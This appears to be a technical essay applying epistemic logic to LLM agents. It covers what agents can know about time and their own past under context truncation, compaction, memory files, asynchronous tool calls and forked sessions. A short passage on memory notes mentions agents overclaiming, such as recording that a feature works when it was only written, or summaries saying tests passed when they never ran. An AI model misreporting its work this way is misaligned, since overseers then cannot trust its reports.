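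If α is 1/2, the answer is 1/3. If α is 1, so that "heads and Tuesday" has zero probability, the answer is 1/2. Milano prefers α = 1/2, because the experiment lasts two days whichever way the coin lands. On this view, Beauty learns something when she wakes, because her prior probability of being awake was only 3/4. One may object that she could never find herself asleep. Milano replies that people who buy travel insurance give some probability to dying on the journey, although they could never find themselves dead.

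The same reasoning applies to the resumed session if we imagine three time slots, with the harness using all three in one case and only one in the other. If we treat "now" as a slot picked at random, the probability of a single resumption is 1/4. Adding slots that are empty in both cases doesn't change this result, because it reduces both chances in proportion. But the AI agent isn't running in an empty slot, and anyone who doubts that "now" could have been such a slot will set the prior differently. Milano's model shows where the disagreement lies but does not settle it.

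### The Reflection Principle

Bas van Fraassen's *Reflection Principle* requires an agent's present opinion about an event to lie within the range of opinions it may come to have at a given later time. Monton (2002) quotes this general form in *Sleeping Beauty and the Forgetful Bayesian*. Under the principle, an agent that is certain it will give an event probability 1/3 tomorrow should give it probability 1/3 today.

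The principle always holds for an agent with synchrony and perfect recall. Halpern proves that such an agent's probabilities for runs change only by conditioning on what it learns. The pieces of evidence it could have at a given tick divide the runs into separate groups, so its present probability is an average of its possible later ones, weighted by how likely each piece of evidence is.

Forgetting can make an agent violate the principle even if it has a clock. An agent that has just seen a coin land heads gives heads probability 1, but it may know that in a year it will have forgotten the result and will give heads probability 1/2. Monton explains that van Fraassen can satisfy the principle by allowing vague opinions. If the agent's later opinion is the whole range from 0 to 1, any present probability lies within it. An agent that must always give a single number cannot satisfy the principle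 this way.

An agent can lose recall in the formal sense without any of its records changing. Conitzer describes an example by the philosopher Frank Arntzenius in which a person experiences A if a fair coin lands heads and B if it lands tails. Later, false memories of A will replace any memories of B. Someone who experienced A keeps a true memory but can no longer rely on it, so their probability of heads drops from 1 to 1/2. An agent is in the same position if someone might have edited its notes, even if nobody has.

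Halpern also proves that the Halpern–Tuttle rule always satisfies the range form of Reflection if an agent has perfect recall but no clock. The Elga rule can violate it, as in the two-run model, where Beauty gives heads probability 1/2 on Sunday while knowing that she will soon give it 1/3. Elga accepted this and took the case as a counterexample to Reflection.

Arntzenius discusses another case, due to John Collins, where the two rules agree and a problem remains. A prisoner has two clocks that run perfectly but are an hour apart, and each is equally likely to be right. The lights go out at midnight if a fair coin landed heads and stay on if it landed tails. Suppose the clocks read 11:30 and 12:30 and the lights are on. If the slow clock is right, the coin could have landed either way. If the fast clock is right, midnight has passed, so the coin landed tails. Three of the four equally likely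 runs remain, and the coin landed heads in only one of them, so the probability of heads is 1/3.

That is what the prisoner will think at 11:30 if the slow clock is right. If the fast clock is right, the clocks will then read 10:30 and 11:30, and the prisoner will still think 1/2. So even without forgetting anything, the prisoner knows in advance that the probability of heads at 11:30 will be either lower than it is now or the same, with an average of 5/12.

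Halpern replies that the present value of 1/2 still lies within the range from 1/3 to 1/2, although at its edge. He adds that the prisoner has no reason to defer now to "what I will think at 11:30", because the prisoner won't know when it is 11:30. *Stopping to Reflect* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane 2004), a response to Arntzenius's examples, makes essentially the same point using *stopping times*, which are times that an agent can recognize when they arrive. Even if an agent never loses information and always updates by conditioning, a later time may not be a stopping time for it. In the paper's formal terms, this means the agent is still unsure, when that time arrives, whether it has arrived.

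A small change to the story supports this diagnosis. In Halpern's version, the prisoner knows that the slow clock is right, and so can tell when it is 11:30, but doesn't know which of the two clocks the jailer uses to turn off the light. At 11:30 the light will be on with probability 3/4, in which case heads has probability 1/3, or off with probability 1/4, in which case heads is certain. The average is 3/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 1 = 1/2, which is the prisoner's present probability of heads.

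Milano defends Beauty in the same way. Monday is not a stopping time for her, so Reflection does not require her Sunday and Monday opinions to match, whether she answers 1/2 or 1/3.

This defence does not answer Conitzer's example against the Halfer Rule, the philosophers' counterpart of the Halpern–Tuttle rule. The experimenters toss two fair coins and wake Beauty on both days. They show her the first coin on Monday and the second on Tuesday, but she cannot tell the coins apart, and by Tuesday she has forgotten Monday. If she sees heads, three runs remain, heads–heads, heads–tails and tails–heads, each with probability 1/3, so her probability that the coins match is 1/3. The same is true if she sees tails. Her probability therefore falls from 1/2 on Sunday to 1/3 on both days, whatever she sees. If the experimenters then tell her the day, it returns to 1/2 whichever day it is, and she knew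 beforehand that it would. She forgets nothing between holding 1/3 and returning to 1/2, and she can recognize the moment when they tell her the day.

The Elga rule gives 1/2 throughout, since two of the four equally likely heads awakenings are on the heads–heads run. A defender of 1/2 in the original problem can also get this result by treating the present awakening as a random draw from all the awakenings on the actual run. But Conitzer notes that this approach faces a puzzle from John Pittard, in which two participants with the same information arrive at different probabilities.

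The example does not contradict Halpern's theorem, because Beauty lacks perfect recall, but it does suggest that the Halpern–Tuttle rule is a poor guide for agents that lack both a clock and a full memory. In the resumed session, even an irrelevant detail can change the rule's answer. Suppose that the harness puts a long random number into the context at each resumption, and that the agent keeps none of the earlier numbers. A session with three resumptions is about three times as likely to produce any given number as a session with one. Both rules now give a probability of 1/4 to a single resumption, whereas the Halpern–Tuttle rule gave 1/2 without the random number. Request identifiers or randomly sampled text could have the same effect in a real context.

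### Identifying one's copy

So far the agent has been unsure only about the time. A harness can also run several copies of a session at once. Suppose that at noon it starts one copy with probability 1/2 and three copies otherwise. All copies have the same context, which includes the correct time.

In the usual model, each copy is a separate agent, and K for copy 2 is defined by comparing only copy 2's states. Copy 2 is active only on runs with three copies, so by this definition it knows that there are three. But its context is identical to that of a copy running alone, so it cannot actually tell. The statement "I am copy 2" is also neither true nor false at a point, because all the copies exist at that point.

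To fix this, we can add the missing individual and use triples (r, m, i), which correspond to Lewis's centred worlds. Two triples are indistinguishable if the local states are the same, even when they belong to different copies:

(r, m, i) ~ (r′, m′, j) if and only if copy i's state at (r, m) is the same as copy j's state at (r′, m′).

Both rules still apply if N(r) counts triples instead of points. But synchrony no longer makes the rules agree, because several triples can share a run and a tick. Every copy knows that it is noon, yet the Halpern–Tuttle rule gives probability 1/2 to there being only one copy, while the Elga rule gives 1/4.

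If each copy has a label in its context, both rules give the same answer, but that answer depends on how the harness assigns the labels. If it numbers the copies from 1, a copy that reads "2" or "3" knows there are three. A copy that reads "1" could be on either kind of run, and both rules give 1/2, just as they do for Beauty once she learns that it is Monday. If the labels are long random numbers, both rules give 1/4.

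## Truncation, summaries and memory files

A clock in the context would have settled the case of the resumed session, and it takes up much less room than a complete record of the past. If an agent runs long enough, the harness has to remove part of that record, and what the agent can still know depends on which part it removes.

### The price of a clock and the price of a history

A synchronous agent needs a different local state at every tick, so over T ticks it needs at least T states, which take about log₂ T bits to tell apart. Counting the seconds in 30 days takes 22 bits. A 32-bit clock can count 2³² seconds, which is 136 years.

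The amount of memory an agent needs for perfect recall depends on what it observes, because its state has to distinguish all the sequences of local states it might have gone through. For example, an agent that checks a server once a minute for 30 days makes 43,200 checks, each of which returns "up" or "down".

| Property | What the state has to determine | Bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| synchrony | the number of the check | 16 |
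| perfect recall | the first result and the number of changes since | 17 |
| both | every result | 43,200 |

Perfect recall alone takes little memory here because the sequence leaves out repeated results, so the agent only has to remember the changes between "up" and "down". If it also has a clock, it has to remember what each check returned, and there are 2⁴³²⁰⁰ possible patterns. Having both lets an agent know how long things took, but requires far more memory than either property does separately.

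Even so, 43,200 bits is only 5.4 kilobytes. Language-model agents work with text, which is bulkier. At 100 tokens a minute, an agent accumulates 4.32 million tokens in 30 days. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* lists context windows of one million tokens for the company's recent models, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 1,050,000, of which at most 922,000 can be input. An agent accumulating 100 tokens a minute would reach that input limit in a little over six days.

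A hundred tokens a minute is also slow. In *Context engineering* (He, 2026), a research agent works on eight long review documents, and opening the first four in a single step adds about 165,000 tokens.

Harnesses usually start removing text well before the window is full, because models use long contexts less reliably. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, accuracy and recall decline as the number of tokens grows, an effect called *context rot*. Information in a long context is still part of the local state, so the agent knows it in the sense of K, but the model is more likely to miss it.

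### Four ways to shorten a context

The simplest method is to delete the oldest messages. The UK AI Security Institute's *Compaction* describes how Inspect, its software for testing models, does this. When the context reaches 90 percent of the window, Inspect keeps the system prompt, the original input and, by default, the newest 80 percent of the other messages. It makes another cut each time the context fills up again. Anthropic notes that chat interfaces such as claude.ai can also drop the oldest messages first. Neither document mentions a marker showing where messages were removed. The agent sees its original task followed directly by messages from the middle of the work, and a much shorter run might have produced the same text.

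Tool results often make up much of a context. In He's run without any removal, file contents made up 96 percent of the final context. A harness can therefore save a lot of room by clearing only old tool results. Anthropic's *Context editing* explains how the company's API, the interface through which a harness calls the model, can do this. By default, clearing starts when the prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens. The API keeps the three latest results and replaces each older one with a placeholder, so that the model can detect that something is missing.

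Clearing tool results leaves the agent's own calls in place, so the agent still knows which commands it ran and in what order, but it no longer knows what they printed. Game theorists call this kind of forgetting signal loss. If developers also clear the calls' parameters, the agent may no longer know which commands it ran.

He describes clearing as lossless so long as the agent can call the tool again. That is true only if the second call returns the same result, as it does for a file that nobody has changed. If the agent printed the date just before it started the tests and the harness has since cleared the result, printing the date again gives the present time, not the starting time. Likewise, checking a build's status again shows a later stage of the build.

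A harness can also clear the reasoning that a model wrote before it acted or answered. When a developer switches this on in Anthropic's API without changing the settings, the API keeps only the reasoning from the current turn. A new user message starts a new turn, but a tool result does not. So when the user comes back to ask about the tests, the API removes the reasoning the agent wrote before starting them. Without this setting, as of June 2026, the API kept earlier reasoning on recent Opus and Sonnet models and removed it on older ones and on all Haiku models.

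Anthropic mentions no placeholder for cleared reasoning. Losing the reasoning matters when it contained a decision that the agent neither acted on nor wrote down elsewhere. Suppose a user asks an agent to think of a number and then tries to guess it. If the agent chose 37 in its reasoning and the harness removes that reasoning, the remaining context is compatible with any number, and the agent does not know which one it chose.

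*Compaction* goes furthest, because it replaces whole stretches of the conversation with a summary, which the model usually writes itself. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* explains that developers can request a summary or set a threshold that triggers one, and can keep recent turns word for word. Another version runs in the developer's own program and replaces the entire history. In Anthropic's example of this version, a history of more than 50 exchanges and nearly 100,000 tokens shrinks to between 2,000 and 3,000 tokens.

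The instructions for writing the summary largely determine what survives. The default instructions in the developer-side version cover the user's request, the work completed, the files changed, the errors encountered, the next steps and the user's preferences, but not when anything happened or how many steps it took. Anthropic advises against this kind of compaction for tasks that need "precise recall of early conversation details". A developer can replace the default instructions, for instance to require the start time of every running job.

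He checked one summary for six details from the documents the agent had read. Three were central to the task, such as the median lifespan of a laboratory worm, and three were single cells from appendix tables. The summary contained all three central facts and none of the others. The check covered only one summary from one run, and it was a text search, so a hit for "18" would count even if the number referred to something else. A miss is better evidence, because a figure missing from the summary is gone from the context unless the agent rereads the file.

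Compaction can also remove the record of an action. In the developer-side version, if compaction starts while a tool call is waiting for its result, the software deletes the call before the model writes the summary. Afterwards, the model makes the call again if it still seems necessary. If the tool had already sent an email, for example, the agent could send it again, with no record of the first email in its context.

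OpenAI's compaction produces an encrypted item instead of a readable summary. The item carries "key prior state and reasoning" into the next request, and some earlier messages may remain alongside it. Outsiders cannot read the item, so they have to test the agent to find out what was preserved. The item has a limited size, so some information is certain to be lost in a long enough session.

All four methods break perfect recall, since two runs with different pasts can now lead to the same context. They differ in their effect on the step clock:

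| Method | What the agent loses | Marker | Can it still count its steps? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| deleting old messages | the oldest part of the conversation | none mentioned | not in general |
| clearing tool results | what earlier calls returned | a placeholder for each result | yes, if the calls stay |
| clearing reasoning | why it acted, and unrecorded decisions | none mentioned | yes, from its calls and messages |
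| compaction | whatever the summary leaves out | the summary itself | only if the summary gives a count |

Some Claude models receive a running token count after each tool call, such as 35,000 of 200,000 tokens used. The count measures how full the context window is, so unlike a step clock, it should fall whenever the harness removes text. Newer Claude models do not receive this count.

### A polling agent with a sliding window

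A small example shows how deleting messages can destroy both properties. An agent checks the status of a job once per step. The harness keeps the standing instructions and the three latest results and deletes everything older. On one run, the fourth check returns "error" and all the others return "running":

| Step | Context without times | Context with times |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | running, running, running | running (1), running (2), running (3) |
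| 4 | running, running, error | running (2), running (3), error (4) |
| 5 | running, error, running | running (3), error (4), running (5) |
| 6 | error, running, running | error (4), running (5), running (6) |
| 7 | running, running, running | running (5), running (6), running (7) |

If the context doesn't include times, it is the same at steps 3 and 7, so the agent does not know which step it has reached and the system is not synchronous. Perfect recall fails too, because the agent has left a state and come back to it. The agent knows at step 4 that there has been an error, but no longer knows this at step 7.

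Perfect recall fails here only because of the error. If the checks could never return anything but "running", the context would stay the same from step 3 onwards. The agent would lose its step clock, but it would keep perfect recall because the local-state sequence omits consecutive repetitions.

If the harness adds the step number or the time to each result, as in the right-hand column, the same context no longer occurs at two different steps. This restores synchrony but not perfect recall. On another run, the fourth check also returns "running", yet the context at step 7 is the same as on the run with the error. The agent knows that it is at step 7 and that four earlier results have dropped out of the window, but not what they were.

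A larger window only postpones this. If the harness keeps the latest 100 results, the agent forgets the error 100 steps after it happened. One extra bit in the context, set when the first error occurs, would let the agent know permanently that there has been one. Storing a job's starting time takes a couple of dozen bits. An agent that can foresee a question needs to keep only the answer, while perfect recall takes much more memory because it covers every difference between the agent's possible pasts, including those that nobody will ever ask about.

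### Do unread files count?

A *memory tool* lets the agent choose what to keep. With Anthropic's version, the model issues tool calls to create, read, change, rename or delete files in a directory, and the developer's application carries them out. The files persist between sessions. When developers combine the tool with clearing, the model gets a warning as its context nears the clearing threshold, so it can save what it needs.

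He shows the effect in a second session that builds on an earlier one. The agent opened four of the eight source documents when it had the earlier notes, and all eight when its memory directory was empty. Its context grew to about 334,000 tokens without the notes, compared with 173,000 with them.

Whether an agent with such files remembers its past depends on whether the files belong to its local state. Assume for now that the notes are always correct. Suppose an agent writes "started the full suite at 14:07" to a file, the session ends, and a new session begins with the user's question about the tests. In another run, the note is "started the quick suite at 13:20", but the new session begins with exactly the same context.

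| | Local state is the context | Local state includes the files |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the agent know which suite it ran, before it opens the file? | no | yes |
| Does it know after it opens the file? | yes | yes |
| Does it have perfect recall if the file holds selected notes? | no | no |
| Does it have perfect recall if the file holds everything so far? | no | yes |

If an agent's local state is only its context, even a complete memory file does not give it perfect recall. Perfect recall has to hold at every point, and it fails at the start of a new session, when the context no longer determines what happened before. The agent regains that knowledge a step or two later, when it opens the file.

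For a single step of the model, the context alone is still the better definition, as it was for the session log. The wider definition is also hard to limit, because if an unread note counts, so should any web page the agent can open.

The temporal operators can describe the agent's position without extending the local state. Let φ be the proposition that the agent ran the full suite. Kφ is false before the agent opens the file, but ◇Kφ is true if it will always open the file. Anthropic's API adds an instruction to the system prompt that is meant to secure this. It tells the model to check its memory directory before doing anything else and to assume that its context might vanish at any moment. ◇Kφ then holds on the runs where the model follows the instruction.

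In the format that Anthropic recommends, the directory listing contains the size and path of each file but no date. An agent that finds two progress reports cannot tell from the listing alone which is later, unless the file names indicate the order.

### What a note is evidence for

So far, we have assumed that the notes are correct. In general, an agent that reads "I did X" knows that it did X only if it did X in every possible run with the same context.

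Such runs are easy to produce. Suppose that an agent writes "deployed version 12" and then deploys it. If the session can break off between the two steps, the note can exist without the deployment. Writing the note afterwards removes this possibility but creates another, because the session can now break off after the deployment and before the note. The order determines what the agent can know when it resumes, provided that no step fails for any other reason:

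| When the agent writes the note | If it finds the note | If it finds no note |
| --- | --- | --- |
| before acting | it may or may not have acted | it knows that it has not acted |
| after acting | it knows that it has acted | it may or may not have acted |

If an agent writes "about to deploy" before the action and "deployed" after it, it is uncertain only when it finds the first note without the second. It can then check the server. If it can't check, whether to write a note before or after acting depends on which mistake does less harm. An agent that messages a customer might prefer to write the note first, because it would then risk failing to send a message rather than sending it twice.

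The note also has to match what the agent established. An agent that has only written the code for a login page may record that "the login page works", which is a stronger claim. To prevent this, Anthropic's guidance recommends that an agent mark a feature as complete only after testing it from end to end. A summary produced by compaction has to meet the same condition. If the model that writes it sometimes reports that tests passed when they never ran, the agent cannot know from the sentence "all tests pass" that they did.

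The developer's application controls the storage that holds memory files, so other people or programs may change them. If several agents share a directory, "I" in a note may refer to an agent other than the one reading it.

A note can be good evidence of what happened even when it doesn't give the agent knowledge. If 990 of 1,000 runs with the note "deployed version 12" include a successful deployment, an agent that finds the note should be 99 percent confident that the deployment succeeded, other things being equal. That may be enough to start the next task, but perhaps not enough to delete the previous version.

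### Notes that change and logs that only grow

The memory tool lets an agent replace text and delete files. Anthropic suggests telling the agent to do so when its directory becomes cluttered, and advises developers to remove files that nobody has opened for a long time. In He's second session, the agent edited the file from the first session. After an edit like that, the agent can't work out from the file what it used to contain. If it replaces "server up" with "server down", it keeps the current status but loses the fact that it once knew the server was up, so perfect recall fails even if the local state includes the files.

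The harness can avoid the problem by keeping an append-only log of every input, call and result, each with its time. If the agent's local state includes this log and a current clock reading, the agent has both synchrony and perfect recall, as in the earlier design that kept all messages with their times.

An incomplete log can show that the agent sent an email, but a missing entry does not show that it sent none. A log without times records the order of events but not their duration. If someone can alter the entries, a line may appear in runs where the event never happened, so the agent has the same reason to doubt the log as it has to doubt an ordinary note.

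A full record of an agent's session takes little storage. At roughly four characters per token, the 4.32 million tokens of a 30-day session come to about 17 megabytes of text. Many harnesses already keep such a record. Inspect keeps all the messages when it shortens what the model sees, and with Anthropic's context editing the developer's application keeps the unedited conversation. But the agent may have no tool for reading the record.

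The memory tool truncates files longer than 16,000 characters when it displays them, so an agent would need more than a thousand views to read a 17-megabyte log, and the text would overflow its context several times. The agent has to search the log instead. If a search for "email" finds nothing, the agent can conclude that it sent no email only if the log is complete and would have recorded an email using that word. On the narrow definition of the local state, then, even a perfect log lets the agent look up any part of its past but never know all of it at once.

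### When less context works better

Deleting text from an agent's context can never add to what the agent knows about the world, in the sense of K. If the agent knows φ from the shortened context, then φ is true at every point that leads to the same shortened context. Those points include every point with the same full context, so the agent already knew φ before the deletion. If performance improves, it must be because the model makes better use of the remaining text, or because the task can continue when it would otherwise have filled the context window.

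In September 2025, Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* reported that clearing old tool calls and results improved agents' performance on an internal set of search tasks by 29 percent over the baseline. Adding the memory tool raised the gain to 39 percent. In a separate test of 100-turn web searches, clearing reduced token use by 84 percent and let agents finish tasks that would otherwise have failed because they ran out of context.

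The announcement doesn't give the underlying scores for the search tasks, so the 29 percent gain could reflect better attention to a shorter text, fewer runs that hit the limit, or both. The company announced the result alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5, which has a 200,000-token window. With windows five times as large, agents should run out of room less often, and clearing may help less.

Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6*, from March 2026, quotes a customer who raised an agent's context limit from 200,000 tokens to 500,000 and found that the agent used fewer tokens overall. A testimonial chosen by the vendor is weak evidence, but the effect is plausible because writing a summary uses tokens, and so does finding out again what the summary left out.

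Newer results suggest that models are getting better at using their own notes. In June 2026, Anthropic had two models play the card game Slay the Spire with and without persistent memory files. The files improved Claude Fable 5's performance three times as much as that of Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier model. Anthropic does not say how large either improvement was, and the comparison measures the benefit of the notes, not the effect of clearing the context. Both models had the same kind of storage, so the difference presumably came from what they wrote down and how they used it later.

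## Waiting, asynchronous tool calls and copied sessions

An agent can lose track of wall-clock time even if the harness never removes anything from its context. As with the tests, the text is the same however long an absence lasts, unless the harness adds the time. Instructing the model to keep track of time does not help, because no part of it runs between a reply and the next input.

A long tool call creates the same kind of gap within a turn. The result "all tests passed" reads the same whether the tests took ten seconds or two hours, unless the test program prints how long they took.

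A harness can easily record such gaps. clankercode's *idle-timing*, a plugin for Claude Code, saves the time at the end of each turn and adds the length of the gap to the user's next prompt. The agent then knows how long the user was away, even if it does not know the date or the time of day. But the plugin restarts its timer when Claude Code compacts the context. If the agent replies at 14:00, Claude Code compacts the context at 16:00 and the user writes at 16:05, the agent is told that the gap was five minutes, although the user was away for more than two hours.

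### Results that arrive out of order

With an *asynchronous tool call*, the agent does not have to wait for the result, which arrives later. An agent with several such calls open may receive the results in a different order than the jobs finished in.

Suppose an agent starts job A at 14:00 and job B at 14:02. A finishes at 14:04 and B at 14:06. The harness first checks on A after ten minutes and on B after five, so B's result enters the context at 14:07 and A's at 14:10. What the agent knows depends on which of these times the context includes:

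| Times in the context | When did A finish? | When did B finish? | Which finished first? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | between its start and the arrival of its result | between its start and the arrival of its result | unknown |
| start and arrival | between 14:00 and 14:10 | between 14:02 and 14:07 | unknown |
| start, arrival and completion | 14:04 | 14:06 | A |

Without any times, the agent cannot tell whether A finished before B started or after B's result arrived, so it cannot conclude that B was the quicker job. When B's result arrives, the agent does not know whether A is still running.

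The arrival times show that A took at most ten minutes and B at most five, but they do not show which finished first, because the two intervals overlap. If no result ever took more than two minutes to arrive, the same times would show that B finished by 14:07 and A no earlier than 14:08. In general, if two results arrive g minutes apart and the delay is never more than d minutes, the jobs finished in the order of arrival whenever d is less than g. An agent that wrongly assumed a two-minute limit here would conclude that B finished first.

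Completion times give the right order and show that both jobs took four minutes, provided the clocks agree. If A and B ran on different machines whose clocks could each be wrong by a minute or more, the two-minute difference would not prove that A finished first.

The agent also has to know which result belongs to which call. If both calls ran the same command and the results had no labels, it could not match them up. Claude Code prevents this by returning an identifier for each background command.

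Messages from the user can arrive out of order too. Anthropic's *Interactive mode* explains that if a user types a message while Claude Code is running tool calls, the agent receives it when those calls finish. A shell command that the user queues runs only after the whole turn ends. So if a user queues a command and then a message about its output, the agent may read the message before the command has run. If the user types "don't delete the logs" while a command is deleting them, the message appears in the context after the command's result, just as it would if the user had objected after the deletion.

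### Long jobs and scheduled wake-ups

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that lets a harness use tools provided by other programs, called servers. MCP's *Tasks* feature lets a server answer a tool call with a handle for a long-running task instead of a result. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the feature appeared as an experiment in November 2025 and became an extension in the July 2026 specification.

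The handle contains an identifier, a status, when the server created and last updated the task, and a suggested interval for checking on it. The harness checks until the task ends, or subscribes to notifications if the server offers them. It can do this without running the model, so the agent learns those times only if the harness copies them into the context.

A task has no field for its completion time, but the work on a completed task cannot have finished after the task's last update. The Model Context Protocol's overview states that a completed, failed or cancelled task never changes state again, so the last update to a completed task is probably the one that recorded its completion. In one of the specification's examples, the server created the task at 10:30 and last updated it at 10:50, so the work took at most 20 minutes. It may have taken less, since a server that relies on another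 job system may be slow to notice that a job has ended.

When an agent asks a server to cancel a task, the server has to acknowledge the request but does not have to stop the work, and the task may still finish normally after the acknowledgement. An agent that has received only the acknowledgement therefore knows that the server got its request, but not whether the work has stopped.

Claude Code runs background jobs itself and can notify the agent about them. Anthropic (2026) describes a Monitor tool that watches a background process and adds each event to the transcript as a new message. Since May 2026, when a helper agent finishes in the background, the notice has also included how long the helper ran.

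A harness can also wake an agent after a delay. According to Anthropic's documentation on scheduled tasks, Claude Code can repeat a prompt at fixed intervals or let the agent choose each delay, from one minute to one hour. If the agent chooses 20 minutes, it knows on waking that nearly 20 minutes or more have passed. It can't put an upper limit on the elapsed time, because a scheduled prompt waits if the agent is busy.

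An agent can't reliably measure elapsed time by counting wake-ups. If several runs of a recurring task come due while the agent is busy, Claude Code sends the prompt only once. It also delays most recurring tasks by up to half the interval, and at most 30 minutes, so that different users' tasks don't all start at once. For an hourly task this delay is the same each time, but being busy can add to it. The agent might receive one wake-up 59 minutes late, the second a minute after that and the third an hour after the second. Three hourly wake-ups therefore guarantee only that more than an hour has passed since the first, although they would normally span two hours.

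Similarly, OpenAI's *Codex for almost everything* announced that Codex can schedule future work for itself and wake up automatically. OpenAI's glossary defines a "heartbeat" as a recurring wake-up that returns Codex to the same conversation. Tech Dev Notes' *Codex CLI 0.141.0-alpha.3* (2026) also lists a tool for pausing during a run. An agent that requests a 300-second pause knows afterwards that at least 300 seconds have passed, provided the tool works as intended.

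### Clock readings go out of date

The OpenAI developer rka-oai (2026) added time reminders to Codex in *current time reminders impl for system clock (2/n)*. The harness writes the current time into the history just before certain model requests and again after compaction. Vaughan (2026) explains in *Giving Codex CLI a Clock* that the feature is off by default and that users set how many model requests pass between reminders. When it is on, the model can also call a tool to read the clock. If the clock fails, the harness stops the turn so that the agent does not continue with an old time.

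Vaughan (2026), in *Time-Aware Agents*, presented the feature in June as part of version 0.142, but by the end of August described it as available only in test versions.

A reading shows the time at which the harness took it, so it becomes *stale* as the agent keeps working. Suppose the harness adds a reminder before every fifth request, and each step takes 2 to 9 seconds. By the last request before the next reminder, the latest reading is four steps, or 8 to 36 seconds, old. If one of those steps is a two-hour tool call, the reading is more than two hours old. Vaughan points out that an agent making few requests could go for many hours between reminders.

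A reminder before every request removes most of this uncertainty, but time still passes while the model writes its answer. Suppose an agent may deploy a program only before 17:00. It might read 16:59:30, correctly conclude that deployment is still allowed, and issue the command at 17:00:10 without knowing that the deadline has passed. A safer command would check the time itself and deploy the program only before 17:00.

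Even with an accurate clock, an agent may not know the user's date. The Codex reminders give the time in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). When it is 22:00 in California in summer, it is 05:00 UTC the next day. If a user there asks for something "tomorrow morning" and the agent goes by the UTC date, it will schedule the task a day late. To avoid this, the agent also needs the user's time zone.

Some signals measure work rather than time. Vaughan (2026) describes token budgets in Codex that several agents share, with reminders of how much remains. Waiting for a tool uses no tokens, so an agent cannot tell from the budget how long a wait lasted. It can, however, work out how much the other agents have used. If the remaining budget has fallen by 40,000 tokens since the last reminder and the agent has used 5,000 of them, the others have used 35,000.

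### What agents can learn about each other without a shared clock

A shared budget passes information between agents through the harness. Without a shared clock or a similar channel, agents have to rely on messages. Fagin and colleagues study this in asynchronous systems, where nothing limits how slowly agents work or how long messages take. In their model, each agent's local state is its history: its initial state, the messages it has sent and received, and its own actions.

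Suppose a planner agent asks a builder agent to compile a program. When the builder finishes, it tells a tester agent, and the tester tells the planner. The planner now knows that the builder has finished, because on every run where the planner receives this message, the builder finished first.

In an asynchronous system, the planner can learn this only through such a chain. Fagin and colleagues base the proof on *potential causality*, a relation that Leslie Lamport introduced in 1978. Event e potentially causes event e′ if e is the sending of a message and e′ is its receipt, if both happen to the same agent and e comes first, or if a series of such links leads from e to e′.

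If no such series leads from the end of the build to anything in the planner's history, we can remove the end of the build and every event it potentially caused from the run without changing that history. The shortened run is also possible, since the builder may be arbitrarily slow. The build is unfinished in this run, so the planner does not know that it has finished.

Chandy and Misra proved a more general result in *How Processes Learn* (1986), which also covers knowledge about other agents' knowledge. *Causality, Knowledge and Coordination in Distributed Systems* (2011) explains that each layer of knowledge must correspond to a link in the chain. For the planner to learn that the tester knows about the build, a chain must lead from the builder to the tester and then to the planner. A message directly from the builder would tell the planner about the build, but not whether the tester knew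 of it. Any finite exchange produces only finitely many layers, so agents in such a system can never gain common knowledge they did not have at the start.

An agent can also lose knowledge by sending a message. Suppose the builder may edit a configuration file only with the planner's permission. Until the planner gives permission, it knows that the builder has not changed the file. Once the planner sends permission, it no longer knows this, because the builder may already have received the message and edited the file.

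The theorem also implies that if k agents edit a file one after another, and the system guarantees that no two of them ever edit it at once, they need at least k − 1 messages.

Potential causality also limits what agents can know about the order of events. Fagin and colleagues prove that even if all agents pooled their knowledge, they could tell that one event came no later than another only if the first potentially caused the second. In the earlier example, if jobs A and B ran on different machines and exchanged no messages, comparing their logs would not show which finished first unless the logs included times.

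With Lamport's *logical clocks*, each agent keeps a counter, raises it at every event and attaches its value to every message. An agent that receives a message moves its own counter past the attached value. Causes therefore always have lower numbers than their effects. But if neither of two events caused the other, the one with the lower number may have happened hours later.

When delivery times are limited, an agent can learn that a message has arrived by waiting. *Agent-time Epistemics and Coordination* (2012) gives an example in which one person waits until a message to another is guaranteed to have arrived. Similarly, suppose the planner sends a notice to the builder and the tester at the same moment, and every message arrives within five minutes. Five minutes after receiving its copy, the builder knows that the tester has the notice too, although the two have exchanged no messages. The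 builder needs only a timer, which doesn't have to agree with any clock the tester has.

Such limits also let an agent learn from silence. Chandy and Misra prove that without time-outs, no agent can detect that another has failed, because a crashed agent sends nothing and a slow one may send nothing for just as long. If a working helper always answers within ten minutes, silence after that means that the helper or the connection has failed. If the developer only guessed the ten-minute limit, the helper may still be working.

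### Retries, forks and restored checkpoints

A harness can send the model the same context more than once. It may repeat a request after a connection fails, restore a saved point (a *checkpoint*), or *fork* a session, which means starting another continuation from the same history. Anthropic's developer documentation describes continuing, resuming and forking sessions as ways to return to an earlier run. The model generates its answer from the context and random sampling, neither of which records other attempts.

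Suppose the harness saves a session after turn 10. The agent continues and emails a customer at turn 12. The user dislikes the result and restores the saved session. The context ends at turn 10 again, but the customer still has the email. The context would be the same if the agent had never gone past turn 10, so the agent does not know whether it has emailed the customer. The transcript of this branch is complete, but it does not include the branch in which the email was sent.

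If we treat all the branches as one agent, restoring a checkpoint breaks perfect recall, because the agent returns to a state it had left. It also breaks the step clock, since the agent counts ten turns but has taken at least twelve. If we treat each branch as a separate agent, each can have perfect recall. The branch that sent the email is then a different agent, so the restored branch can learn about the email only through a chain of messages, for instance by checking the sent mail folder.

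A restored session's context can also be out of date. According to Anthropic, Claude Code does not restart background commands when a user resumes a session that had ended. The transcript may show that the agent started a test run, for example, but not that the run stopped when the session closed. If the last message contains a clock reading, it looks as recent as it did when the harness saved it.

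Text from an abandoned branch can also reappear. Releasebot's *Claude Code Updates & Release Notes* lists a fix for a bug that brought retried or edited messages back into a session's context after a failed request and a restart. An agent affected by the bug could have read an instruction the user had already replaced.

The harness can give an agent more information by adding something new after it copies or restores the context:

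| Addition | What the agent can know | What it still does not know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| current time | when this attempt is taking place | whether there are other attempts, earlier, later or at the same moment |
| new random identifier | which log entry belongs to this attempt | how many other attempts there are, unless it can read a complete log |
| attempt number | how many attempts came before | whether more will follow |

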